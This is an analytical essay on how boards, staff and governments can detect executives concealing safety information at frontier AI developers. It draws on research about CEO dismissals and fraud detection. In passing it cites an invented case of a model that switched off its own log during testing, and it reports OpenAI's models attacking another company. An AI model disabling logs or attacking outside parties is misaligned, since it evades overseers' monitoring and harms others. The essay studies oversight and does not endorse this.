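The example is also quite sensitive to its assumptions. If close questioning exposed half of the executives who had something to hide, a reassuring briefing would lower the chance of concealment to 5.5%, making it slightly stronger evidence against concealment than silence from the channel. The case that boards know only what executives tell them therefore depends on how easily executives can keep up a false story.

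### Contradictions, second accounts and duties to disclose

An executive who lies to a committee has to stay consistent with that lie at every later meeting. If each meeting carries a 10% chance that a document, a colleague or an incident will contradict them, they have a 43% chance of getting through eight meetings without being contradicted. Executives who expect to work with the same committee for years may reasonably decide that lying isn't worth the risk.

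In a technical field, this reply holds for plain facts, such as whether a test took place or when the chief executive received the result, but it is much weaker for judgements. An executive who said in March that a model was unlikely to deceive its users can say in June that new tests changed that assessment, and this will often be true. New models also bring new tests, so an old assurance may go out of date before any evidence contradicts it. Executives take even less risk by leaving something out, because they have made no statement that anyone could disprove.

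Directors can also put the same question to several people. The SSC's contact with the safety teams and the staff comments on Anthropic's risk reports both give overseers a second account to compare. People covering something up have to coordinate to give matching accounts of a simple event, which people telling the truth can usually do without preparation.

Comparing accounts is harder when the question is technical. Two honest engineers may give conflicting answers because they read an ambiguous result differently. They may also agree only because they rely on the same summary or report to the same executive. A committee therefore needs a member who can check their accounts against the raw results. The SSC has two, Kolter and Christiano. Neither member of Anthropic's committee is a machine-learning specialist, though Narasimhan has run a drug company and should know a good deal about how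 badly designed trials can mislead.

Having experts on a committee creates a smaller problem. Shapira and colleagues warn that overloaded boards rely too much on those they regard as experts. If the rest of the SSC defers to Kolter and Christiano on technical matters, executives have only two people to satisfy, and the other members add little to the committee's chance of noticing a gap.

A duty to disclose is a more serious challenge to Ferreira and Adams, because the chief executive in their model is free to say nothing. OpenAI has accepted some duties of this kind in its agreements with the attorneys general, and Anthropic has done so in its own policy. In the numerical example above, toughness would again be an advantage if a rule made the chief executive tell the tough board everything, because the board could then overrule the chief executive 60% of the time instead of 20%.

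It is hard to check whether executives have complied with a duty to report. In a technical field, a committee can check for items it specifies in advance, such as a full list of tests. But it can't specify a danger that none of its members has thought of, and executives still decide which tests to run and whom to assign to them. The duty covers soft information least well, because a rule can't easily oblige a chief executive to mention that the head of testing seems worried.

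Disclosure duties can also worsen the problem of boards having too much to read. A finance chief quoted by Pantelides called the habit of including everything just in case "saturation bombing". A chief executive could meet a broad duty by sending the SSC 500 pages of test results three days before a release. Kolter or Christiano could probably find the log test in those pages, but only if they knew it mattered and had enough time to look for it.

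## The case for overseers with their own staff, or for oversight by the state

A full-time SSC analyst could spend three days reading those 500 pages, and could have asked for the raw results weeks earlier. Some critics of part-time oversight therefore want to keep the boards and give them their own staff. Others expect executives to outlast any overseer inside the company's structure, and want the government to do the oversight instead.

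### Board 3.0

After diagnosing boards as thinly informed, Gilson and Gordon propose a new model they call Board 3.0. In their history, Board 1.0 was the board of the 1950s and 1960s, full of the chief executive's colleagues, friends and bankers. Board 2.0 is today's board of part-time independent directors. Board 3.0 would keep some of those directors and add a few "empowered" ones to monitor the company's strategy and how well managers run the business. The empowered directors would have their own committee, an in-house office of analysts and the right to hire outside consultants.

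These overseers would be mid-career professionals paid mostly in long-term stock. Gilson and Gordon would also limit the overseers' terms, to give them less time to grow close to management.

The model comes from private equity firms, which buy whole companies, change how they are run and later sell them. Such a firm usually gives each company a board of six people or fewer, including one or two "operators" from the firm. An operator sets the agenda and talks often to the chief executive and the chief executive's direct reports. The board sometimes meets weekly and can dismiss the chief executive. The firm's analysts have access to the company's internal information. Together, the firm's senior staff and analysts spend thousands of hours a year monitoring one company. If five safety committee members each worked 321 hours a year, the higher of the survey averages for public-company directors,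 they would work about 1,600 hours in total, less than one full-time employee.

Gilson and Gordon mainly wanted directors who could credibly tell large investors whether management's plan was better than the share price suggested, rather than directors who could detect concealment. They also thought the model would suit complex businesses such as banks, whose failure hurts the wider economy. They would leave compliance to the ordinary directors, so a safety version would have to give the analysts to the committee that checks compliance. It would also have to pay overseers differently, because an overseer with a fortune in company stock gains from a launch just as the executives do. A fixed salary would solve that problem but would remove some of the motivation that Gilson and Gordon hoped to borrow from private equity.

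Their evidence that the model works is mainly the success of experienced private equity firms. They acknowledge that much of the early gain came from debt and tax advantages. Profits are also a poor measure of whether a board found out what executives were hiding. The proposal is more convincing as a way to give overseers enough hours and access than as a tested way to catch concealment.

### The SSC's lack of known staff

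In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain made a similar argument about OpenAI in a report whose five signatories include Whitmer and Calvin. The SSC consists only of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had assigned anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had announced its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, but these were for grantmaking and general operations. It still had no chief executive of its own.

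The coalition also quotes what Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, said at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about researchers, so his answer doesn't prove that the committee has no analysts. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

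OpenAI may have given the committee help that outsiders can't see. The company must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources for free, under an agreement that is not public. Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI as only "potentially noncompliant" with this term, and asks it to publish figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to technology. Christiano, who was appointed to the SSC later that month, is another expert, but he is also a part-time member.

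Staff on loan from the company would only partly meet the need, because an engineer who expects to return to an OpenAI team in a year has a reason not to embarrass its managers. OpenAI's nonprofit could afford to hire its own people. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Twenty analysts costing $1 million each would take up at most 2% of that spending.

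### Objections to giving overseers a staff

The staff could become a second management. If the committee's analysts comment on every test plan, engineers may have to answer to two sets of managers, and executives can blame the analysts when a test goes wrong. Gilson and Gordon list friction with management among the drawbacks of Board 3.0, which is partly why they would make it optional.

The staff could instead have the right to read records and question employees, but not to give instructions. In the invented case of the model that switched off its log, an analyst would only have to find the ten trials in which the model could reach the log and tell the committee about them. This limit would be hard to enforce, because an analyst who notices a badly designed test will want to say so. But the committee would be better off getting some unwanted advice about test design than never hearing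 of the test.

Capture is a more serious problem. Analysts who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to share their views, and the company may offer them the best-paid next job. Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management shows that such a move is possible. Term limits give analysts less time to form friendships with the engineers, but also force them to look for another job sooner. Overseers could ban their analysts from joining the company for several years after they leave, but this would make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

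A third objection, based on Ferreira and Adams's model, is that executives will confide less in a board that monitors them closely. This objection is weaker for recorded information, because staff who can search the test database will see the logged result whether or not the chief executive trusts the committee. Executives can respond by writing less down and discussing awkward matters by phone, so the committee might gain hard information but lose soft information. That would probably still benefit a committee that currently gets little of either.

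Gilson and Gordon expect some chief executives to ask for empowered directors. Opening the company to informed critics is a credible sign of confidence, because an executive with something to hide would find it risky. The board could infer less from a refusal, since plenty of honest executives also dislike interference.

### Why some want the state to look

A committee's analysts are only as secure as the committee. Directors' terms end, stockholders can amend a company's rules, and a chief executive the board dismisses can return within days, as Altman did. A government agency doesn't need the company's consent to keep investigating. It may also be able to demand documents and question executives under oath, in which case an executive who lied would be committing a crime, not just risking their job as they would by lying to a board.

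In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that audits should be mandatory and independent, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups called AI companies' recent promises of openness a step forward, but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The same month, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, where many of the companies are based, called for a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

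### What the state can already do

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the most lasting role at OpenAI. Under the restructuring terms, OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own special voting rights. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which would give them technical help that their offices probably lack. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spoke of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable" when Delaware's review ended.

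Outsiders don't know how often the meetings happen or what anyone says in them. The notice periods cover control and governance, so the attorneys general would not learn of a dangerous test result through them. This supervision also depends on OpenAI's parent being a charity, and Anthropic has no such parent.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies more widely. It requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protects whistleblowers. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions, so it can be as poorly informed as a part-time board.

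The law may also encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI's older, voluntary framework commits it to working with outsiders on evaluations. In the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input", as Not For Private Gain noted.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger tools for getting documents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News, reportedly for records on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Courts can enforce such demands. But the FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers, mostly after the fact, and has no general duty to check what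 executives tell their boards.

Under an executive order, federal review of models before release is formally voluntary. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, describes a less orderly process in practice, in which the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export-control directives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

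### Three bills that are not law

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals before it and had passed none. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| Proposal | Status | Who would check the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |
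| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Schiff, not law | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed bill, not law | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address concealment. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover part of the period that a release veto misses. They would also see the tests first-hand instead of depending on a briefing. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the Act's three sponsors, defended the plan by saying "No industry gets to police itself" in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

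Under the draft, the government's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model only if somebody else told it about the danger.

The MONITOR Act would draw out evidence in the same way as the SSC's veto. It would also miss tests that officials don't know about, unless a verification organisation found them.

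### Whether the state has the expertise, and what else it wants

The federal body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small for systematic assessment. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". It favours the original FRONTIER Act, under which the government would license private verifiers and set the standard they apply. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) likewise argued that this arrangement would draw on the industry's specialists and their greater capacity.

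This objection is stronger against having the state judge danger than against having it check for concealment. Deciding whether a model can build a weapon takes rare skill, but much less is needed to check that a company's report includes every test in its database. An evaluator with access could start checking before anyone had agreed on the right tests.

If AI developers choose and pay their private verifiers, a strict verifier could lose business, so the licensing authority would have to oversee the verifiers as well as the developers. Gilson and Gordon made a similar objection to a proposal to hand the work of boards to specialist firms. They gave the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, where the partner who had the final say on a client's accounts was paid partly for keeping that client.

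The state also has aims other than safety. In August 2026 five Democratic senators pressed the Trump administration over what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called its "unpredictable" oversight and "opaque" standards. They are the president's political opponents, but Third Way's account of improvised decisions on releases supports their criticism. The government is also a customer of AI companies. Fortune reported that OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts. A company that expects its inspector to punish it over an unrelated dispute has good reason to share as little as possible, much like the chief executive facing a tough board.

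Companies can also influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. This is one critic's reading of a draft, but it weakens the case that state oversight would be independent of the companies.

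Supporters of legislation can reply that published standards and appeals to the courts would leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. That is a good argument for replacing the present arrangement with a statute, but it offers less reassurance about the emergency power to block a model, which the SAFE AI Act would give to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee.

### The facts in dispute

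Supporters of the veto, of independent staff and of the state disagree partly because they expect different answers to these questions:

- **What leads boards to dismiss chief executives?** If boards act mainly on poor profits and share prices, a safety committee that suspects concealment will have few precedents for acting on softer evidence.
- **Who usually uncovers what executives hide?** The veto looks stronger if directors often do. If employees do, overseers need a direct route to them, and if regulators do, the case for the state improves.
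- **Do a board's decisions last?** A veto and a staff are both of little use if executives, investors or employees can reverse whatever the overseers decide.
- **Was the warning there to find?** Before OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026, the company's records may or may not have contained enough for a well-staffed committee to see the danger.
- **Do access rights, staff and resident inspectors find hidden problems where organisations have tried them?** They may instead come to share the views of the people they watch.
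- **How early can overseers act?** If they wait for proof they may be too late, but if they act on a hunch they may do more harm than the concealment would have done.

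## When boards dismiss chief executives and what information they use

Boards of large American companies dismiss roughly 3% of their chief executives each year. That figure is partly guesswork, because companies rarely admit to pushing a chief executive out. Researchers have to infer dismissals from the announcement, press reports and the executive's age.

### Telling a dismissal from a retirement

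US rules require a listed company to report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not to explain it. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), by the research firm exechange, reports that about 31% of announcements between 2017 and 2025 gave no reason. Boards and executives usually both want a departure to look voluntary, because the board avoids a possible lawsuit and the executive has a better chance of finding another job.

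The most common way of sorting departures is a set of rules that the economist Robert Parrino published in 1997. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, apply the rules in three steps:

1. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the board fired the executive, or that the executive left under pressure or over a policy disagreement.
2. If the press reports nothing of the kind and the executive is under 60, the departure still counts as forced unless the company cites death, illness or another job. A retirement at that age also counts as forced if the executive gave less than six months' notice.
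3. Researchers then reverse some of the judgements about executives under 60, either because the press gives a convincing personal or business reason or because the executive stays on as chair of the board.

The age limit strongly affects which departures count as dismissals. Suppose a board discovers that its chief executive misled it and quietly asks the executive to retire within a month. The departure counts as a dismissal if the executive is 58, but at 61 it counts as a retirement unless a journalist reports that the board asked for it.

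exechange instead gives a departure one point for each of nine warning signs, such as short notice, a short time in the job, a vague explanation or a weak share price. It treats a score of eight or more as a dismissal. In August 2024, for example, Starbucks announced that its chief executive was "stepping down", and exechange scored the departure at nine. A regulatory filing the next day called it a termination "without cause". Because a weak share price adds a point, the score can't provide independent evidence that weak share prices lead to dismissals.

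Methods that use only public information probably miss some dismissals. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in the working paper *What do Boards Really Do?*, read a year of private minutes from 11 Israeli companies. Four replaced their chief executive or were in the process of doing so. In at least two of those cases, the board forced the executive out, but the departure could have looked voluntary from outside.

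### How often boards do it

The table compares four counts. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010), the source of the first count, covers large American companies from 1970 to 2006. *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman) covers listed North American companies from 1994 to 2019.

| Source | Period | Chief executives dismissed each year | Share of departures that were dismissals |
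|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1970–2006 | About 2% | 17% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | 1993–2010 | 2.8% | 24% |
| Lyman | 1994–2019 | About 3% | 25% |
| exechange | 2025 | About 4% (estimate) | 39.8% |

The estimate for 2025 combines two sources. About 11% of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest listed American companies, announced a new chief executive that year, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025). If 39.8% of those changes followed a dismissal, boards dismissed a little over 4% of chief executives. Dismissals may have become more common, but exechange also uses a different method, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. exechange's figures, which all use one method, range from 18.7% of departures in 2017 to 41.6% in 2024.

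*Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026) reports 101 chief executive departures at companies in the world's main share indices in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier. That was the lowest first-half total in nine years, but it includes retirements and all other departures as well as dismissals.

Departures over misconduct are much rarer. exechange found allegations of misconduct behind 44 of the 2,705 departures it studied between 2017 and 2025, or 1.6%. In an index of 3,000 companies, that is about one case a year for every 600 companies. The most common specific allegations were relationships with employees (seven cases) and disrespectful behaviour (six). There is no separate category for misleading the board, though such cases could be among the four breaches of fiduciary duty or the 14 unspecified violations of company standards. These figures don't measure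 how often executives conceal things, because a board may never find out, or may find out but describe the departure as a retirement.

Few directors have much experience of dismissing chief executives. At a dismissal rate of 3% a year, a director who serves for ten years has about a one-in-four chance of seeing the board dismiss one for any reason.

### Taylor's model of a hesitant board

To test whether a dismissal rate of 2% a year is too low, Taylor built a model to estimate how many chief executives a board would dismiss if it cared only about shareholders.

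In the model, a board hires a chief executive without knowing how able they are. It starts with a guess based on how much chief executives vary in ability. Each year it sees the company's profits, which reflect both ability and luck, and revises the guess. If its estimate falls below a threshold, the board dismisses the chief executive and hires someone new, whose ability is also uncertain. The threshold is lower when replacing a chief executive is more expensive, so the board tolerates a less able one.

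A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a chief executive's ability is the number of percentage points they add to the company's annual return on assets, compared with an average replacement. The board's first guess is zero, and it gives that guess as much weight as four years of results. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the company's returns relative to its industry, the board's estimate after t years is

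(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ) / (4 + t)

If the company trails its industry by 5 points every year, the estimate is −1.0 after one year, −1.7 after two, −2.1 after three, −2.5 after four and −2.8 after five. A board with a threshold of −1.5 dismisses the chief executive after two years, while a board that has a threshold of −2.7 because it dreads the dismissal process does so after five.

Taylor then looked for the cost of dismissal that would make the model produce as many dismissals as real boards do. He found that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of Taylor's business school, gives a higher average of $1.3 billion. About $300 million of that is a real cost to the company, such as severance pay, recruitment and disruption. The other $1 billion is what Taylor calls entrenchment, the costs that directors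 feel but shareholders don't, such as stress or the loss of an ally. Without entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year.

Taylor inferred directors' reluctance from dismissals that the model predicted but that did not happen, so the figure depends on the model being right and on the count of dismissals being complete. If some of the retirements in his data were actually dismissals, boards were less reluctant than he estimated. In his summary of the paper, Taylor adds that shareholders might sensibly accept some entrenchment to attract a talented chief executive.

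Entrenchment also varied between companies, and Taylor found almost none in the larger half of the S&P 500, possibly because directors of prominent companies worry more about their reputations. That is mildly encouraging for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose overseers are also in the public eye. Having more independent directors seems to help only a little. Using a similar model, Lyman estimated that boards with few independent directors treat a dismissal as about 15% more costly than boards with many do.

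### Retirements that follow bad results

Jenter and Lewellen estimate how many departures would not have happened if the company had performed well, and call these performance-induced turnover. This method doesn't require them to decide which departures were dismissals.

Some chief executives leave even when results are excellent, because they are old, ill or tired of the job. Jenter and Lewellen use the departure rate at the best-performing companies to estimate how often this happens, and assume that it happens equally often elsewhere. Any extra departures at worse-performing companies must then be due to the worse performance. In one of their estimates, 7.7% of chief executives leave each year in the top tenth of companies by share performance, and 18.7% in the bottom tenth. The rate of performance-induced turnover in the bottom tenth is therefore

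(18.7% − 7.7%) / (100% − 7.7%) ≈ 12%

The division allows for chief executives who had both reasons to leave in the same year.

Across all 2,977 companies in the study, this method puts performance-induced turnover at 4.4% of chief executives a year, or 38% of all departures. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that nobody in the top tenth left over performance. A second method, which drops that assumption, gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures. Both estimates are well above the 2.8% a year that Parrino's rules classify as forced.

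The difference comes from departures that the rules classify as voluntary. These were about twice as common after the worst results (13.7% a year) as after the best (6.8%), which would be odd if they were ordinary retirements. Some of these chief executives may have resigned without any pressure from the board, so performance-induced turnover is not a count of dismissals. But it suggests that boards are considerably less passive than Taylor's billion-dollar figure implies.

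Jenter and Lewellen also reject the standard account of how boards learn, which Taylor's model shares. They found that boards gave results from three years earlier about a third of the weight of the previous year's, and almost ignored anything older. In the formula above, a bad result counts equally however old it is. Boards' response to new results also hardly weakened during a chief executive's first ten years, whereas in the formula the first result moves the estimate by a fifth of its value and the tenth by only a fourteenth. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that boards act as if a chief executive's ability, or their fit with the company, keeps changing. Alternatively, boards may use the threat of dismissal to keep executives working hard, in which case it makes sense to judge them on recent results.

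### Misconduct and founders

The same study followed 412 chief executives who were in office at the end of a period of misconduct, such as false accounting or backdating stock options. Over the next five years, 21% of them left each year, compared with 12% in other years. Misconduct raised the estimated rate of performance-induced turnover from 6.2% to 16.5%. But it had no significant effect on departures at companies that performed very well. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards appear willing to forgive misconduct if results are good enough.

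This finding is tentative, because few of the 412 executives are likely to have run the best-performing companies. It also concerns misconduct that eventually became public, often through a lawsuit or an investigation, so it doesn't show what boards do with evidence that only they have. Still, it is bad news for the oversight of frontier developers, because directors may find it easy to excuse a chief executive who was not fully open about a safety test if the company's sales are growing quickly.

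Founders had about the same rate of performance-induced turnover as other chief executives (7.9% against 6.9%, not a significant difference), but they left for other reasons only about half as often (3.4% against 6.3%). Jenter and Lewellen offer two possible explanations: founders rarely retire while the company is doing well, and boards struggle to force them out over anything except a poor share price. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both founders, so the second explanation would apply to a dispute about candour at OpenAI or Anthropic.

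### What directors know that outsiders don't

Studies of listed companies can show that a falling share price makes a dismissal more likely, but not what directors noticed in meetings, because researchers don't have that information. Taylor found that profits alone predict dismissals rather badly. He thinks this is because boards also use other signals, such as how the chief executive spends their time or whether the company is gaining market share.

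Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2012), in *Monitoring Managers*, had access to much of this private information. They studied 473 companies in 19 formerly communist countries, all partly owned by private equity funds. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had invested in the funds, and its staff wrote a confidential report on each company twice a year. The reports drew on notes of board meetings, interviews, accounts and site visits. The companies had 665 chief executives over the whole period. Boards fired 181 of them, and only 11 left voluntarily.

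The study compared hard and soft information. The hard information was the company's performance against its budget, on a five-point scale from far below to far above. The soft information was mainly whether directors thought the chief executive was incompetent or wrong for the job.

Boards dismissed 6.8% of chief executives in an average year. The chance of dismissal was 30.6 percentage points higher if directors had judged the chief executive incompetent the year before. A one-step drop on the scale of performance against budget raised it by 8.5 points. The comparison slightly favours soft information, such as directors' judgements, because directors who call a chief executive incompetent are already close to dismissing them. But those judgements drew on more than budget results, since the company had just met or beaten its budget in 46% of the cases where directors first judged a chief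 executive incompetent. Directors also tended not to dismiss chief executives for bad luck or honest mistakes.

Thirteen countries changed their laws to let boards dismiss chief executives, which previously only a shareholders' meeting could do. Before the change, a judgement of incompetence raised the chance of dismissal by 22.5 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect grew by a further 26.2 points, while the effect of a missed budget stayed the same. Cornelli and colleagues explain that a missed budget is easy to prove to shareholders, whereas an impression of the chief executive is much easier to share with fellow directors who have dealt with the same person.

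This is a problem for any structure in which the people who form an impression of an executive are not the people who must act on it. If two members of Anthropic's safety committee found Amodei evasive, they might persuade directors who had attended the same meetings. The trustees see less of him, so they would have more reason to ask for proof.

The study has much less evidence on dishonesty. Directors complained about shirking, self-dealing, empire-building or an easy life at only 27 companies, and these complaints did not significantly raise the chance of dismissal. Seven involved self-dealing, including one in which management used false invoices to inflate its results. Boards fired two of those seven chief executives. Three others were majority shareholders and could not be fired, one bankrupted the company, and one turned out to be innocent. So boards can act on private doubts about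 competence, but this study has too few cases to show whether they also act on those about honesty.

These directors were also unusually motivated, because their funds held about a third of each company on average and made money only if they could sell their stake at a profit. However, Cornelli and Karakaş's *CEO Turnover in LBOs* found that after private equity funds bought a company outright, chief executive turnover fell from 14.5% to 9.2% a year and depended less on performance. The paper suggests that inside information let the funds judge executives over a longer period. A well-informed safety committee might likewise dismiss fewer people, because it could distinguish a test failure that nobody had foreseen from one that somebody had hidden.

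### What the minutes of board meetings record

Ordinary part-time directors behave rather differently. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) reports the final results from the minutes of 11 Israeli companies, each wholly or about half owned by the government. The sample covers a year of meetings at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 decisions and updates from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

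Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study found that boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, in 2.5% of decisions, and were given more than one option only 1% of the time. Boards asked for more information or a further update on 8% of the subjects they discussed. With about six subjects per meeting, that is roughly one request every two meetings. They took an initiative on 8.1% of subjects. The study calls boards active monitors because in 63% of meetings they did at least one of three things: disagree with the chief executive, ask for more information or take an initiative.

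Directors and executives often settle an argument before the vote, so a low rate of disagreement does not prove that a board is weak. The working paper describes two boards that wanted large cuts to a proposed budget. One demanded a new budget from its chief executive. The other approved the original after its chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence. The minutes record that the second board agreed with its chief executive, though it had plainly objected.

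Another case in the working paper comes close to concealment. A young chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running daily operations. He regularly reported operating figures to the board until they got so bad that he stopped. The directors had seen the earlier figures, so they had a chance to notice the gap, but they still took many months to agree that he was the wrong person. Some of them told him so, he found a good job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

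These companies clearly differ from AI developers. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and the chief executive attended almost every meeting. The minutes also leave out private conversations, where a director might be more willing to raise a suspicion. But the directors had a legal duty to monitor the chief executive, and the minutes give no reason to expect that they would discover something the chief executive had set out to hide.

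### Safety has no share price

At listed companies, the best-documented reason for dismissing a chief executive is poor results that outsiders can also see, partly because researchers can measure those results but not private impressions. Directors who are close to the company and have money at stake do act on soft information. But the soft information Cornelli and colleagues measured mostly concerned whether somebody could run a business, and a board that misjudges this will usually see the effect on profits within a few years.

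A board can slowly learn about a chief executive's ability from profits, but it may take much longer to notice that it has misjudged safety, because years without an accident are weak evidence of care. Suppose a careful chief executive runs a 1% risk of a serious accident each year, a careless one runs a 5% risk, and the board thinks it equally likely that it has either. After three years without an accident, the chance that its chief executive is careless has fallen only from 50% to 47%. After ten years, it is still 40%.

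Smaller incidents and failed tests happen more often than large incidents, so a safety committee could learn much faster from them if executives reported them. Directors all see the same share price on the same day, which makes it easier for them to agree that something is wrong. A safety committee has no equivalent measure and may have to decide based on one member's reading of a disputed test.

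AI boards may still behave differently from the boards in this research. Directors of OpenAI's operating company may consider only the mission when they decide on safety, so they should not excuse a misleading briefing because the company's valuation is rising. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity. Nobody has studied enough boards with such rules to know whether they change how directors act when dealing with a popular and successful chief executive.

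Dismissal is also the most drastic step a board can take. A board that almost never dismisses anyone could still intervene often in smaller ways, which require much weaker evidence. The datasets on chief executives' departures would not record these interventions, such as the two formal delays that Zico Kolter described in court or a request for missing data that held up a model.

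## Who uncovers what executives hide

A board can delay a release or ask for missing data only if something has made it suspicious. The best evidence on how suspicions arise comes from financial fraud, because lawsuits and newspapers leave a long record of it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

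### Who exposed 216 frauds

The three economists started from 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. Lawyers file such suits almost automatically after a sharp fall in the share price, so the list should include nearly every important fraud that became public. The economists kept American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those that settled for under $3 million, which left 216 cases. Companies nearly always settle without admitting wrongdoing, so some of these cases may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

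For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reason to hide their part in exposing a fraud, so the researchers credited them with any case in which bets against the company had risen unusually sharply beforehand.

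In 64 of the 216 cases (30%), the company's own board or management revealed the fraud. The study doesn't separate the two, and most of these cases followed a change of managers or a financial crisis. That sounds more like new managers disclosing what they had inherited than directors catching a sitting chief executive. But boards may also stop many frauds before anybody outside hears of them. The study could not count those, so it is mainly evidence about what happens after a board has failed.

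The table covers the other 152 cases. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
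| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes checking companies' accounts, together exposed about as many frauds as employees did. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to employees' easier access to information. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to search for it among thousands of companies. Employees may also have exposed more frauds than the table shows, because the researchers could not rule out that some employees had secretly tipped off a journalist.

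Short sellers and analysts exposed more than a quarter of the 152 frauds, but they work largely from published accounts, which reveal little about safety tests. Employees, who exposed 17% of the frauds, are therefore more important in AI than they were in those cases.

### Frauds that nobody finds

All of these cases eventually came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many cases stay hidden, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited Enron, and after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, short sellers and the new auditors had strong reasons to examine those companies closely.

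The method compares former Andersen clients with other large companies over the next two years, counting only misconduct that had begun before the scandal. It relies on two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have been no more likely to misbehave than anybody else's, and the extra scrutiny must have exposed everything they had done. The normal detection rate is then

share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

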